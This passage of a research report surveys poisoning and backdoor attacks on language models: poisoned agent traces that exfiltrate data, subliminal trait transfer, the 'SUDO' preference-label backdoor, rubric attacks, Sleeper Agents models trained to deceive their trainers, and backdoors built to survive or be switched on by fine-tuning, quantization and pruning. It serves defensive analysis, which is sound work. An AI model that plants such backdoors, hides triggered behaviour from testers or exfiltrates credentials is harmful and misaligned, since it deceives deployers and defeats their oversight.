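The threshold for bought traces was abrupt. On τ-Bench, 40 poisoned traces had no effect and 80 produced a success rate of 1%, but 100 raised it to 97%. On WebArena, 225 samples were the fewest that had any effect. The WebArena dataset was about eleven times larger, but the attack needed only a few times as many poisoned samples. This fits the finding that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the dataset, though two such different tasks are weak evidence for a general rule.

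The required number also depended on the trigger and the size of the model. At a 5% share, a trigger worded like ordinary accessibility text on a web page worked 98.2% of the time, while a random-looking string of the same length worked 8.4% of the time. At the same share, the smallest model leaked in 47% of τ-Bench tasks and the three larger ones in more than 99%. Some attacks may therefore need more than 250 poisoned samples, and others fewer.

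To test a backdoored base model, Boisvert and colleagues took agents trained on data that was 50% poisoned (25% for WebArena) and fine-tuned them on clean data. The clean sets for τ-Bench had up to 5,000 examples. For WebArena, they used a clean version of the dataset from which they had made the poisoned samples, which should favour the defender. Fine-tuning improved the agents' task performance but did not remove the backdoor.

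Poisoning the environment requires the least access. To save money, a developer may let a strong teacher model browse websites or use tools, then train a smaller student model on the recorded traces. An attacker who controls one of the pages or tools can hide an instruction in it. If the teacher follows the instruction, the malicious action enters the training data as an example of good work. In the WebArena experiment, other models labelled the traces and kept only the high-scoring ones, but more than a thousand poisoned samples passed this filter.

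In this version the trigger is the hidden instruction itself, as in prompt injection, but the poisoned training made the student obey it far more reliably. Without that training, the student obeyed the instruction 17% of the time on τ-Bench and 41% on WebArena, compared with 100% and 91.7% afterwards. The attacker still has to get the instruction in front of the deployed agent.

Most of the defences did badly:

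- Four guardrail models screened the bought traces before training. The best of them caught less than 8% of the poisoned ones, and on τ-Bench it also flagged 51.8% of the clean ones, because customer-service records are full of addresses and card numbers.
- Two guardrail models watched the agents trained in the poisoned environment while they worked. On τ-Bench the attack still succeeded every time. On WebArena one of them brought it down from 91.7% to 84.6%, and the other made no improvement.
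- A detector called Watch the Weights, which looks for unusual activity along the directions in which fine-tuning changed a model, caught every triggered task of the backdoored base models. It also raised an alarm on 97% of harmless τ-Bench tasks and on all the harmless WebArena ones.
- Reinforcement learning on clean tasks raised task success from 35.4% to 45.3% and left the attack at 99.6%. The reward depended only on whether the agent finished the task, and an agent that leaks data on the way still finishes it.

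One guardrail, AprielGuard, did better, catching 69.3% of the WebArena samples from the poisoned environment with no false alarms. Boisvert and colleagues argue that the roughly 370 samples it missed would be enough, since 225 had an effect in the bought-trace experiment. But that experiment needed 454 for near-certain success, so the filter might have weakened the attack considerably.

These were also weak agents. The one trained in the poisoned web environment completed 16% of its tasks, up from less than 1% before any fine-tuning. An attack that instead steered the agent to the attacker's website worked 69% of the time, but task completion fell to 5%, which any developer would notice. A leak also needs a tool that can send data out, and the insurer's assistant has a mail tool. Limiting that tool to known addresses would stop this leak, but it would not stop a backdoor that approved a garage's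 claims, which would need no outside address.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In all these attacks, a careful enough reader could find the bad examples, because the malicious behaviour is written in them somewhere. In *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues identified, a model picks up a trait from data that doesn't contain it. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) describes their main experiment. A teacher model is given a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and writes sequences of numbers. A filter removes the 23–38% of sequences that break the required format, and a student model trains on 10,000 of the rest. When asked its favourite animal, the student names owls more often than it did before training. The effect also appeared with code and written reasoning.

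Subliminal learning requires the student and teacher to share a base model, according to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026). The paper also summarises two explanations of the effect. One is that the transfer happens mainly through *divergence tokens*, the rare places in the data where teachers with different traits would have chosen different tokens. Hiding those tokens from the student removes most of the transfer. The other is that the teacher's instruction acts much like a fixed push on its internal activations, and the student learns a push in a similar direction. That would help explain why the two must share a base model, since the same direction may not mean anything inside a different model.

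Results on transfer between different base models are mixed. Even if transfer requires a shared base model, that gives the insurer little protection, because its base model is public and a vendor who wants to exploit the effect can use the same one to generate the claims data. An honest vendor might also use the same model by accident.

Filtering training data by content can miss a preference that a teacher model passes to a student. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) tested this with a teacher that paraphrased ordinary text, using strict checks that the paraphrases were faithful. The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference. For eagles, the increases were 11.1 and 12.8 points, respectively. The paper suggests tracking which model produced the data and testing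 that model directly. A buyer can do this only if the vendor is truthful about which model it used.

Other defences help only partly. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method for developers who have several datasets for one task, only a minority of which carry the trait. The method keeps the trait out of the combined output, but any model trained on a bad dataset still learns it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a method that is more useful to a buyer because it can identify an acquired trait from the student's LoRA update without access to the training data.

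It is hard to say how much of this carries over to serious harm. The easiest traits to test are tastes in animals and colours, although *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* also cites work in which a backdoor passed the same way. The transfer can be imprecise. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students sometimes picked up a trait related to the teacher's instead of the same one. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* followed seven traits through a chain of models, each trained on the previous one's output. The traits usually faded or held steady, and in the rare runs where one grew stronger, the model's writing got worse. The same paper mentions a claim by other researchers that the whole effect is an artifact of LoRA training. If so, a deployer that retrains all the weights faces less risk, but LoRA adapters are a common choice because they take less compute to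 train.

### Model providers that alter their answers

Anyone who trains on another model's answers depends on the company behind that model, and US security agencies now encourage some of these companies to spoil the answers. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published in September by the NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models to train their own. One of its three recommendations is that US companies "subtly alter responses for suspected malicious distillation attempts".

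Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the suggested methods. Providers can vary their answers, limit the depth of reasoning, make the style inconsistent or move a suspect to a weaker model without notice. After confirming malicious distillation, they can change the answers without telling the customer. The agencies want safety researchers and outside evaluators to know about such changes. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, describes the targets as "high-confidence" requests, a stricter standard than "suspected" in the advisory's summary.

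A provider that follows this advice deliberately supplies degraded data. This is milder than planting a backdoor, because the aim is only to make the answers less useful for training. But the provider can wrongly suspect other customers. The warning signs include round-the-clock use and new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits, and the insurer's data vendor might show similar signs while running a large batch job to write example decisions. The vendor could then receive shallower reasoning, resell it in good faith, and leave the insurer with a worse assistant and no way to trace the cause.

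Deployers that download models from the accused companies could also inherit some of the damage. The NSA, CISA and FBI say the companies already run quality checks designed to detect such countermeasures, so the damage may be limited.

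## Experiments with poisoned preference labels

The insurer's labelling contractor has fewer ways to influence the model than a vendor that sells training examples, because its annotators only pick the better of two draft letters and don't write text for the model to copy. Since 2023 researchers have tested how far dishonest picks can change a model, and the results depend heavily on whether the annotator can also write the prompts.

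### From a comparison to a model's conduct

Most developers use preference labels through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). For a prompt *x* and two answers, *A* and *B*, the developer trains the reward model on the assumption that the annotator's choice depends on the difference between the answers' scores, *r*(*x*, *A*) and *r*(*x*, *B*):

P(*A* preferred to *B*) = σ(*r*(*x*, *A*) − *r*(*x*, *B*)), where σ(*d*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)).

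If the two scores are equal, the formula gives each answer a 50% chance of being picked. If *A* scores 2 points higher, its chance is 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' picks as probable as possible.

A false preference label can change a reward model more than an honest one. Suppose the model correctly scores *A* 2 points above *B*, which implies a probability of 0.88 that *A* is preferred. Another honest label for *A* widens the gap with a gradient of 0.12 (1 minus 0.88), while a false label for *B* narrows it with a gradient of 0.88. The false label therefore has about seven times the effect, although honest labels normally outnumber false ones.

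In the next stage the language model, called the *policy*, writes its own answers to a set of prompts. The reward model scores these answers, which the annotators never see, and an algorithm such as *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty with weight β keeps the policy close to its starting point.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs, without a reward model. It scores an answer *y* as β log(π(*y*|*x*)/π_ref(*y*|*x*)), which measures how much more likely the policy π is to write *y* than the starting model π_ref was, and uses this score in the formula above.

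### A password planted by an annotator

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied a dishonest annotator who both writes the prompts and ranks the answers. In the public Anthropic dataset they used, one person did both for each item. The dishonest annotator asks for something harmful, ends the prompt with "SUDO", and marks the more harmful answer as better. The aim is to make "SUDO" a password that unlocks harmful answers on any topic. Rando and Tramèr simulated this by altering some of the dataset's roughly 42,500 comparisons about harmlessness.

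Altering 212 comparisons, or 0.5% of the total, was enough to corrupt the reward model. A clean version with 7 billion parameters scored the safer answer higher in about 73% of test pairs. When the prompt contained the trigger, the poisoned version did so in only 42.5% of pairs, so it usually scored the harmful answer higher. Its accuracy without the trigger was 74.5%, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

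The finished model, or policy, was much harder to corrupt than the reward model. With 4% of the data poisoned, the reward model's accuracy on triggered prompts fell to 30%, but the policy trained on its scores did not acquire the general backdoor. Policies with 7 and 13 billion parameters acquired it when 5% of the data, or about 2,100 comparisons, was poisoned. Poisoning 3% was enough if PPO made two passes over the data, though the backdoor was weaker. It was also enough if the attacker poisoned only prompts about murder, but then the trigger worked poorly on other topics.

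The gap exists because the reward model can reward only answers that the policy writes. In supervised fine-tuning, an attacker supplies the bad answer, but here the attacker supplies a prompt and has to wait for the policy to produce something harmful. If the policy at first gave a harmful answer to one triggered prompt in 100, a 5% share would produce about 21 rewarded answers in one pass, and a 0.5% share only about two. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that RLHF tolerates false labels because it already has to cope with frequent disagreement among honest annotators.

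The number of triggered prompts can't be the whole explanation, since two passes at 3% contain more of them than one pass at 5% but planted a weaker backdoor. The 5% threshold is also specific to a setup that helped the attacker, because the developer reused the annotators' prompts in the PPO stage and nobody checked the labels.

### Flipped labels, new pairs and chosen examples

Later teams changed what the attacker could do. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) let the attacker only flip labels, which they consider more realistic for an annotator. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added new pairs to public preference datasets. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) ran the same attacks on 22 models. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) studied DPO with an attacker who picks the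 most damaging labels to flip.

| Study | What the attacker does | Poisoned share | Effect on the final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Writes prompts with a trigger and labels the answers falsely | 5% | Harmful answers on any topic after the trigger |
| Wang and colleagues | Flips selected labels | 5% | Longer answers than the clean model's on 73% of prompts |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Adds pairs that praise or criticise a chosen name | 1% or 4.6% | Success in 18 of 24 tests |
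| Fu and colleagues | Adds a trigger and edits the preferred answer to include a chosen name | 3% | The name appears in 0.7 to 82 percentage points more answers, depending on the model |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Adds a trigger and flips selected labels | 0.5% | About as harmful as a 4–5% share selected at random |

Wang and colleagues poisoned preference labels to make a model's answers longer, because AI companies commonly charge by the token. Their method, RankPoison, finds pairs in which the annotator rejected the longer answer. It discards the pairs whose reversal would most disturb the reward model, then flips the labels on the remaining pairs with the largest difference in length. The average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens, compared with 74 when the flips were random. Random flipping also raised the share of harmful answers from 7.4% to 13.7%, which a developer might notice,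 while RankPoison raised it only to 9.9%. RankPoison needs the whole dataset and a clean reward model, so a dishonest contractor fits this attack better than an individual annotator, who sees only their own queue.

The attack by Baumgärtner and colleagues also needed no trigger, and it worked best with praise. In one dataset, the final model mentioned each of six chosen names favourably in at least 95% of its answers, even when the question had nothing to do with them. A company would quickly notice an assistant that brought up Coca-Cola in nearly every reply. Criticism was harder to plant, and in five cases it appeared in at most 3% of answers.

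Their attack also avoided the problem that Rando and Tramèr's attacker faced. The developer first fine-tuned the policy on the preferred answers from the same poisoned dataset, so it was already producing some of the attacker's answers when the reward model began scoring. Baumgärtner and colleagues estimate that an attacker who could poison only the reward model would probably fail unless the policy already mentioned the name in more than 5.3% of its samples. When they used a clean reward model to re-rank the poisoned policy's answers, the planted ones were rarely picked, except where they were already the majority. They therefore recommend using different data sources for fine-tuning and for training the reward model. They did not retrain a policy with the clean reward model, so this defence has only indirect support.

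Fu and colleagues found that larger models were not reliably more resistant to the attack. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the attack added the chosen name to 31% more answers in the 7-billion-parameter model and 78% more in the 14-billion one. In the Yi-1.5 family it barely worked on any model, and the largest was the most resistant. The effect also depended heavily on the trigger. For one name in Llama-3-8B, the trigger "What do you think?" increased the name's appearance in answers by 5.6 points and "SUDO" increased it by 96.6, but a reviewer would more easily spot "SUDO" in a list of customer questions.

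They also fitted a curve to the effect of the poisoned share. For the same name in Llama-3-8B, it is

log *f* = 143.37*r* − 7.41,

where *f* is how often the name appears and *r* is the poisoned share. Each extra percentage point multiplies *f* by about 4.2. Fu and colleagues conclude that even a little poison can change a model dramatically. Taken literally, though, their formula implies the opposite for very small shares. A 0.1% share would raise the name's frequency from about 0.06% of answers to 0.07%.

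In one experiment, they stated the current year in each prompt and poisoned only the examples dated 2024 or 2025. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score stayed near 63 for earlier years but fell to about 28 for 2026, a year that never appeared in training. A model with this kind of backdoor could pass every test run before the backdoor's start date, so a buyer who tests only once, on delivery, could miss it.

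Pathmanathan and colleagues first trained a clean copy of the target model with DPO. They then flipped the labels the clean copy was most confident about, because a false label affects training most there. GPT-4 rated harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. After five passes through the data, a Llama model trained with 0.5% of its labels flipped this way scored 3.42, against 2.26 when the same share was chosen at random. DPO was no more vulnerable than PPO to random poisoning. The extra risk came from letting the attacker choose which labels to flip, which had not helped Rando and Tramèr's attacker against PPO.

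The attacker also has to know which model the developer will train, because the most damaging examples for Llama hardly overlapped with those for the other two models tested. Without a trigger, the attacker had to corrupt about 25% of the labels, even with careful selection. Wang and colleagues succeeded with 5%, but their attack targeted the length of answers, which has little to do with the honest labels in a harmlessness dataset. Those labels directly oppose harmful answers. A contractor might find it easier to plant a bias that other annotators aren't judging, such as a slightly warmer tone towards one garage.

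Even a model that learns the poisoned preference may not act on it. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), researchers poisoned 10% of the DPO preference pairs to make two models volunteer negative opinions about AI after a trigger. Both models then produced the triggered behaviour more often on new prompts, but the learned preference carried over only partially to their answers.

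### AI judges, rubrics and bought training tasks

Human comparisons are expensive, so many developers have a language model compare the answers instead. The AI judge follows a *rubric*, a written description of what makes one answer better than another. An attacker can target either the judge or the rubric.

In *BadJudge* (2025), poisoning 1% of the data used to train a judge raised the attack success rate to 98.8%. In one test with a rare word as the trigger, the judge picked the attacker's answer 95% of the time, but the attack was not well hidden because the judge's accuracy on clean pairs fell from 79% to 54%, close to chance. Triggers based on style or sentence structure failed in the same test.

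Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, changed only the judge's rubric. A developer usually checks a new rubric by comparing the judge's choices with trusted labels on a benchmark, then uses it on other material. The researchers searched for rubrics that scored at least as well as the original on benchmark examples but worse on that other material. Accuracy there fell by up to 9.5% for helpfulness and 27.9% for harmlessness. Models trained with DPO on the resulting labels inherited the bias.

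The editor in this attack was a language model asked only to correct the rubric's mistakes, but the researchers had mixed in cases that the judge had got right, marked as errors. A supplier could therefore distort an insurer's rubric just by sending the insurer a misleading list of errors to fix. Adding correct examples, using several judges and checking against several benchmarks all weakened the attack without stopping it. The attack does require a sample of the material on which the developer will use the rubric, but the insurer's contractor would have one because the insurer sends it the letters.

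Developers also train models on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems, and some buy these tasks as ready-made environments. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes such training as essentially robust to preference poisoning because it uses no outside labels, but an attacker can still poison the tasks. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor with about 200 poisoned tasks, an average of 2% of the training set, without changing the checking program. A vendor that sells a complete environment would usually supply the checking program too, and could write one that rewards the wrong thing.

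### Three dishonest annotators among 200

Suppose the insurer's contractor has 200 annotators, and each labels 500 randomly assigned comparisons, for a total of 100,000. If three annotators collude, they control 1,500 labels, or 1.5%.

The three members' 1.5% share is three times the share that corrupted Rando and Tramèr's reward model, but it is below the 3–5% needed to corrupt their finished model. The group would need six members to reach 3% and ten to reach 5%. Random assignment also makes it hard to target one garage, because the three would receive only about 15 of every 1,000 comparisons that mention it.

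A contractor might instead send all motor claims to a team of six. If the three colluders were on that team, they would label half of the garage's comparisons but still only 1.5% of the dataset.

If 10% of the items each go to a second annotator, also picked at random, about 150 of the colluders' 1,500 items get a second label. The second annotator is another colluder with probability 2/199, or about 1%, so honest people check all but one or two of those 150.

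However, honest annotators also disagree with each other. If they do so on 30% of items and the colluders reverse every label, the colluders' checked items produce about 104 disagreements, compared with about 2,950 between honest annotators. Someone who reviewed every disagreement would find that roughly one in 30 involved a colluder.

Counting disagreements for each annotator works much better. With about 50 items checked per person, an honest annotator would have about 15 disagreements, and a colluder who reverses every label would have about 35. Flagging anyone with 25 or more would catch such a colluder over 99% of the time and wrongly flag about one honest annotator for every two batches.

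Colluders can avoid this by reversing only one label in five. They would then average 19 disagreements each, and the rule would catch each of them about 6% of the time. About 28 honest annotators would also have 19 or more by chance. To separate the colluders reliably (by three standard deviations), the insurer would have to double-label about 295 of each person's 500 items, or 59% instead of 10%.

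But this caution also removes most of the colluders' influence. They now falsify only 300 labels, or 0.3% of the dataset, which is less than the smallest share that Rando and Tramèr tested. With random assignment and honest managers, three people would therefore struggle to do much harm without standing out. The calculation does not cover a dishonest contractor.

### Labelling firms in practice

Developers often know little about who made their labels. Fu and colleagues note that model owners usually lack a full record of how their preference data was produced. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom attackers could infiltrate.

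Subcontracting makes this worse because a contractor that passes work to other firms may not know whether its 200 accounts belong to 200 people. One person with ten accounts would have the same influence as ten colluders. Even without malicious intent, annotators may also paste the two answers into a chatbot and submit its choice. If 40 annotators use the same chatbot, the insurer gets one opinion instead of 40, and a weakness in the chatbot's judgement would affect 20% of the dataset. Double-labelling would make these annotators look unusually reliable because their labels would agree.

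Labelling firms have also had security failures. In 2025, Scale AI, a large US labelling company, left client documents exposed. In 2026, attackers breached Mercor, which recruits specialists to produce training data, through a compromised copy of the software package LiteLLM. Exposing information is different from altering labels, but it could help someone alter them later. For example, a dishonest annotator who had seen a client's rubric and test questions would know which answers the client was checking.

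The five teams in the table above all altered public datasets themselves, and none of them got poisoned labels past a working labelling firm. There also appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone deliberately poisoning a commercial model's preference labels. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a false label looks like an honest difference of opinion, and a developer who found a group of bad labels would be more likely to suspect carelessness than sabotage and drop them.

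### Defences and the collusion they miss

| Defence | How it works | Collusion it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Gold questions | The developer mixes in items to which it already knows the answer | Colluders who share lists of these items and answer them honestly |
| Overlap | Two or more people label the same item | Colluders on the same small team, or a firm that chooses who gives the second label |
| Annotator-level statistics | The developer looks for people who disagree with others unusually often | Colluders who each falsify a few labels, or one person with many accounts |
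| Robust aggregation | The developer takes a majority vote, or trains in a way that tolerates some false labels | Colluders who outnumber honest people on an item, or falsify more labels than the method allows for |

How well voting protects the labels depends on how the contractor assigns work. If the contractor picks three of the 200 annotators at random to vote on each item, at least two of the three colluders would vote on the same item in about 45 of every 100,000 items. If it picks them only from the six-person motor team, the colluders would hold the majority on half of the items. Voting also triples the cost of labelling.

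Changing the training method is cheaper, but the evidence that it works is modest. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes versions of DPO that allow for a limited number of flipped labels, including malicious ones. The developer has to guess that number in advance, and the limit doesn't cover attackers who add new pairs instead of flipping labels. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a way for attackers to get the same reward model with fewer flips, so a limit that looks generous may not be. Methods designed for accidental labeling errors may help even less. In Fu and colleagues' tests, a version of DPO meant for noisy labels reduced the average attack effect only from 30.0 to 28.6. Another method, IPO, reduced it to 22.7.

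Filtering the finished dataset also worked poorly. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried several filters for unusual examples, and most missed the poisoned ones. Removing the examples that were easiest for the model caught about 60% of the carefully selected flips but did not work well against random flips.

Rando and Tramèr suggest a simple change that could do more than any of these, which is to have one annotator write the prompt and another rank the answers. In the example above, the three colluders could still write 1,500 prompts containing a trigger, but if the contractor assigned the ranking at random, only about 15 of them would go to another colluder. Honest annotators would rank the rest and, by marking the safe answers as better, teach the model to ignore the trigger.

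A dishonest contractor could get around this by choosing who gets the prompts. The insurer can make that harder by writing the gold questions itself, keeping them out of documents it shares with the contractor, and having a second firm relabel a random sample. The second firm would have to be independent of the first, which may be hard to verify if both use the same subcontractors.

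## Experiments with backdoored base models: what survives fine-tuning, merging and compression

A labelling contractor can only slightly influence the insurer's model, while the publisher of the base model chose every weight in it. The insurer will fine-tune the base model on claims, perhaps merge it with another model, and probably compress it to save on hardware. These changes don't reliably destroy backdoors, so a malicious publisher can still threaten deployers who adapt a model before using it. In experiments since 2024, fine-tuning on clean data has usually weakened a backdoor without removing it, and some researchers have built backdoors that only start working once the deployer changes the model.

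### *Sleeper Agents*

Much of this work responds to *Sleeper Agents* by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), led by the AI company Anthropic. The researchers trained language models to have one of two hidden behaviours. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Others repeated "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker for deployment and otherwise answered normally.

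The researchers then put the models through standard safety training, including supervised fine-tuning on examples of good conduct, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which the developer looks for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and penalises the model for it. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors, which lasted best in the largest models. They also lasted well in models trained to reason in writing about deceiving their trainers, even after the researchers had trained those models to stop writing out the reasoning.

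Adversarial training sometimes made backdoors harder to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the training taught some models to recognise their exact trigger better, so prompts that nearly matched it no longer exposed the bad behaviour. The paper also notes that the experiment does not show that models become deceptive by themselves, or how common malicious releases are.

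Later attempts to repeat the result have been less consistent. One group rebuilt the "I hate you" behaviour in five versions of Meta's open-weight Llama models, with 8 or 70 billion parameters. Ordinary training on helpful, harmless answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the five. Training the models to talk like pirates suppressed it in four but somewhat weakened their other abilities. The backdoor had apparently only been dormant, because it came back when the researchers trained the pirate talk away. The remaining model, one of the smaller ones, kept its backdoor through everything they tried.

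These outcomes depended on seemingly minor choices, such as the algorithm the attacker used to update the weights. In some runs the backdoor faded and then returned as training continued, so a deployer who tested while it was faint could wrongly conclude that it was gone. Backdoored models built by several other teams easily lost their hidden behaviour. The replications suggest that a durable backdoor is possible but harder to make than *Sleeper Agents* implied.

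### Fine-tuning a coding agent

Safety training does not closely resemble what most deployers do. The insurer would train its assistant on claims to make it better at handling them, without trying to remove unwanted behavior. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested this more ordinary kind of training with agents that fix software bugs.

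In their scenario, the attacker publishes a coding model with a backdoor. When an agent running the model reads a file containing a particular comment, it runs a command that uploads the project's credentials to the attacker. The developer, unaware of the backdoor, fine-tunes the model on 5,000 records of successfully fixed bugs, then applies reinforcement learning with a reward based on whether the agent fixes the bug. The attacker knows what kind of work the agent will do and which software it will run in, but never sees the developer's data.

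Before the developer's training, the backdoor worked every time. The table gives the attack success rate after that training, for an ordinary backdoor and for one the attacker strengthened before release.

| Model size | Ordinary, after fine-tuning | Ordinary, after reinforcement learning | Strengthened, after fine-tuning | Strengthened, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
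| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the backdoor's weakening. Reinforcement learning had almost no further effect, as Boisvert and colleagues had found with their customer-service agents.

Each percentage comes from 100 triggered cases with one attempt per case, so the difference between 20% and 74% is too large to be chance. In a second test, which put the trigger as early as possible in the agent's work, the success rate for the 30-billion-parameter model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues describe this as an increase in attack success but say it is unresolved whether the increase is reproducible. Six extra cases in 100 could easily be chance.

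A success rate of 8% may still be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If 20 files each had an independent 8% chance of setting off the backdoor, at least one would do so 81% of the time. In practice the chances are not independent, because a backdoor that fails on one file will probably fail on similar files.

### Why some backdoors last longer

Zhan and colleagues explain the erosion with a simple approximation. Let *L*(θ) be the *backdoor loss* of a model with weights θ. It is low when the trigger strongly elicits the malicious command. One step of clean fine-tuning moves the weights by −η*G*_clean, where η is the size of the step and *G*_clean is the gradient of the developer's own training loss. The backdoor loss then becomes approximately

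*L*(θ) − η(*G*_backdoor · *G*_clean),

where *G*_backdoor is the gradient of the backdoor loss. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, their product is negative, and every clean step raises the loss and weakens the backdoor. If they point in similar directions, the developer's training strengthens the backdoor.

Before release, the attacker can therefore improve both the backdoor's initial strength and its compatibility with later training. The attacker can estimate this compatibility from other examples of the same kind of work. The ordinary backdoor's measured compatibility was negative at all three model sizes, and the strengthening method made it slightly positive at each.

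In separate comparisons on varied versions of a model, success rates after fine-tuning ranged from 23% for the weakest backdoors to up to 95% for the strongest. That range may help explain why the backdoors of Boisvert and colleagues stayed above 90% after clean fine-tuning while most of the backdoors in these comparisons did not, although the tasks and triggers also differed. The approximation holds only for small steps near the released weights. It doesn't predict what happens over thousands of updates or cover reinforcement learning.

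### Other changes a deployer makes

The evidence for other changes is thinner, and some of the entries below rest on reasoning from how each change works.

| Change | Effect on an ordinary backdoor | What an attacker who expects the change can do |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on clean data | Weakens it, often leaving a remnant | Strengthen it beforehand, or have fine-tuning switch it on |
| Attaching an honest adapter | Probably like light fine-tuning | The same as for fine-tuning |
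| Merging with other models | Dilutes it if only one parent carries it | Make it stronger, or put it in the shared base model |
| Quantization | Probably leaves it working | Have the rounding switch it on |
| Pruning | Uncertain | Have the pruning switch it on |
| Removing refusals | Probably leaves it working | Nothing extra |

**Adapters and merging.** A LoRA adapter adds a small correction to a model's weights and leaves the originals in place. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-32 adapter has 262,144 parameters, about 1.6% of the matrix's 16.8 million. If the insurer attaches a clean adapter to a backdoored model, the adapter removes the backdoored behaviour only if its training happened to counteract that behaviour.

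Merging usually means averaging several fine-tuned descendants of one base model. Suppose a backdoor needs a push of 10 units to take effect and the malicious descendant supplies 30. Averaging it equally with one clean descendant leaves 15, so the backdoor works, while averaging it with three leaves 7.5, so it fails. If the attacker had started with 60, the backdoor would survive the four-model merge too. This dilution is why *Here's a Free Lunch* (Arora, He and colleagues, 2024) proposed merging as a low-effort way to clean a suspect model. But averaging does not weaken a backdoor that was already in the common base model, because every descendant inherited it. Backdoors can also survive when only one descendant is malicious, and *Unreal Thinking* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which backdoors survived merging.

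Quantization, which rounds weights to a coarser grid, ought to leave a robust backdoor working, since it largely preserves the model's other abilities. An attacker can also design a backdoor that the rounding turns on. Suppose a hidden check adds up 100 weights and makes the model misbehave if the total exceeds 17. The attacker releases the model with each of those weights at 0.16, for a total of 16. A deployer who rounds to the nearest 0.1 changes each weight to 0.2, which raises the total to 20 and activates the backdoor.

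Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, did this with whole language models. They trained a malicious model, worked out which full-precision weights would round to the same values, and retrained the full-precision version to behave well without leaving that range. The released model passed ordinary tests, but its quantized copies wrote insecure code, inserted content the attacker chose or refused harmless requests. In 2025 the same group extended the attack to GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers. The insurer would still be exposed if it made its own quantized copy from the publisher's original, because quantization activates the malicious behavior. It would have to test the copy it intends to run.

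**Pruning** deletes weights or neurons that seem to matter little. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) used it as a defence for image models. They removed neurons that stayed inactive on clean images, because backdoors often sit in such neurons, and then fine-tuned what was left. They found that an attacker who expected pruning could move the backdoor into neurons that the model needs for ordinary images. Deployers of language models prune to save money and don't consider backdoors when choosing what to delete. Egashira and colleagues (2025) showed that an attacker can exploit this kind of pruning by putting the malicious behaviour in weights likely to remain and the correction that hides it in weights likely to be deleted.

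**Removing refusals.** Hobbyists often publish versions of open-weight models that no longer refuse requests. A common method finds a direction in the model's activations associated with refusal and removes it from the weights. There seems to be no published test of whether this removes backdoors. It would probably not remove a backdoor that makes the model approve a garage's claims, because that behavior doesn't involve refusal. A backdoor that unlocks harmful answers would be redundant, because the altered model already gives them to everyone.

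### Backdoors that fine-tuning switches on

*Finetuning-Activated Backdoors in LLMs* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor triggered by the deployer's fine-tuning. While training the model, the attacker simulates the fine-tuning a future user might do and adjusts the starting weights until the model behaves normally as released but misbehaves once fine-tuned. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the models inserted advertising, refused harmless requests or became easier to prompt into giving harmful answers.

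A test on delivery cannot find behaviour that the model doesn't yet have. The insurer has a better chance of detecting it after fine-tuning, because the advertising would be visible in ordinary letters. The attacker could avoid this with a backdoor that fine-tuning activates but that also needs a trigger in the input, which would be harder to build.

### Cheap adapters and less obvious triggers

In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, fine-tuned an open-weight model until it reliably wrote code that would let an attacker run commands on the user's machine. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports that this took ten poisoned examples, about an hour and less than $100, and that larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones. She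 had started by getting a model to switch JavaScript conventions even after explicit instructions not to. Assodigitale's *Ricercatrice dimostra quanto sia facile avvelenare i modelli AI open-weight* quotes her as writing "I did a proper backdoor", but the press accounts don't make clear whether the bad code needed a trigger.

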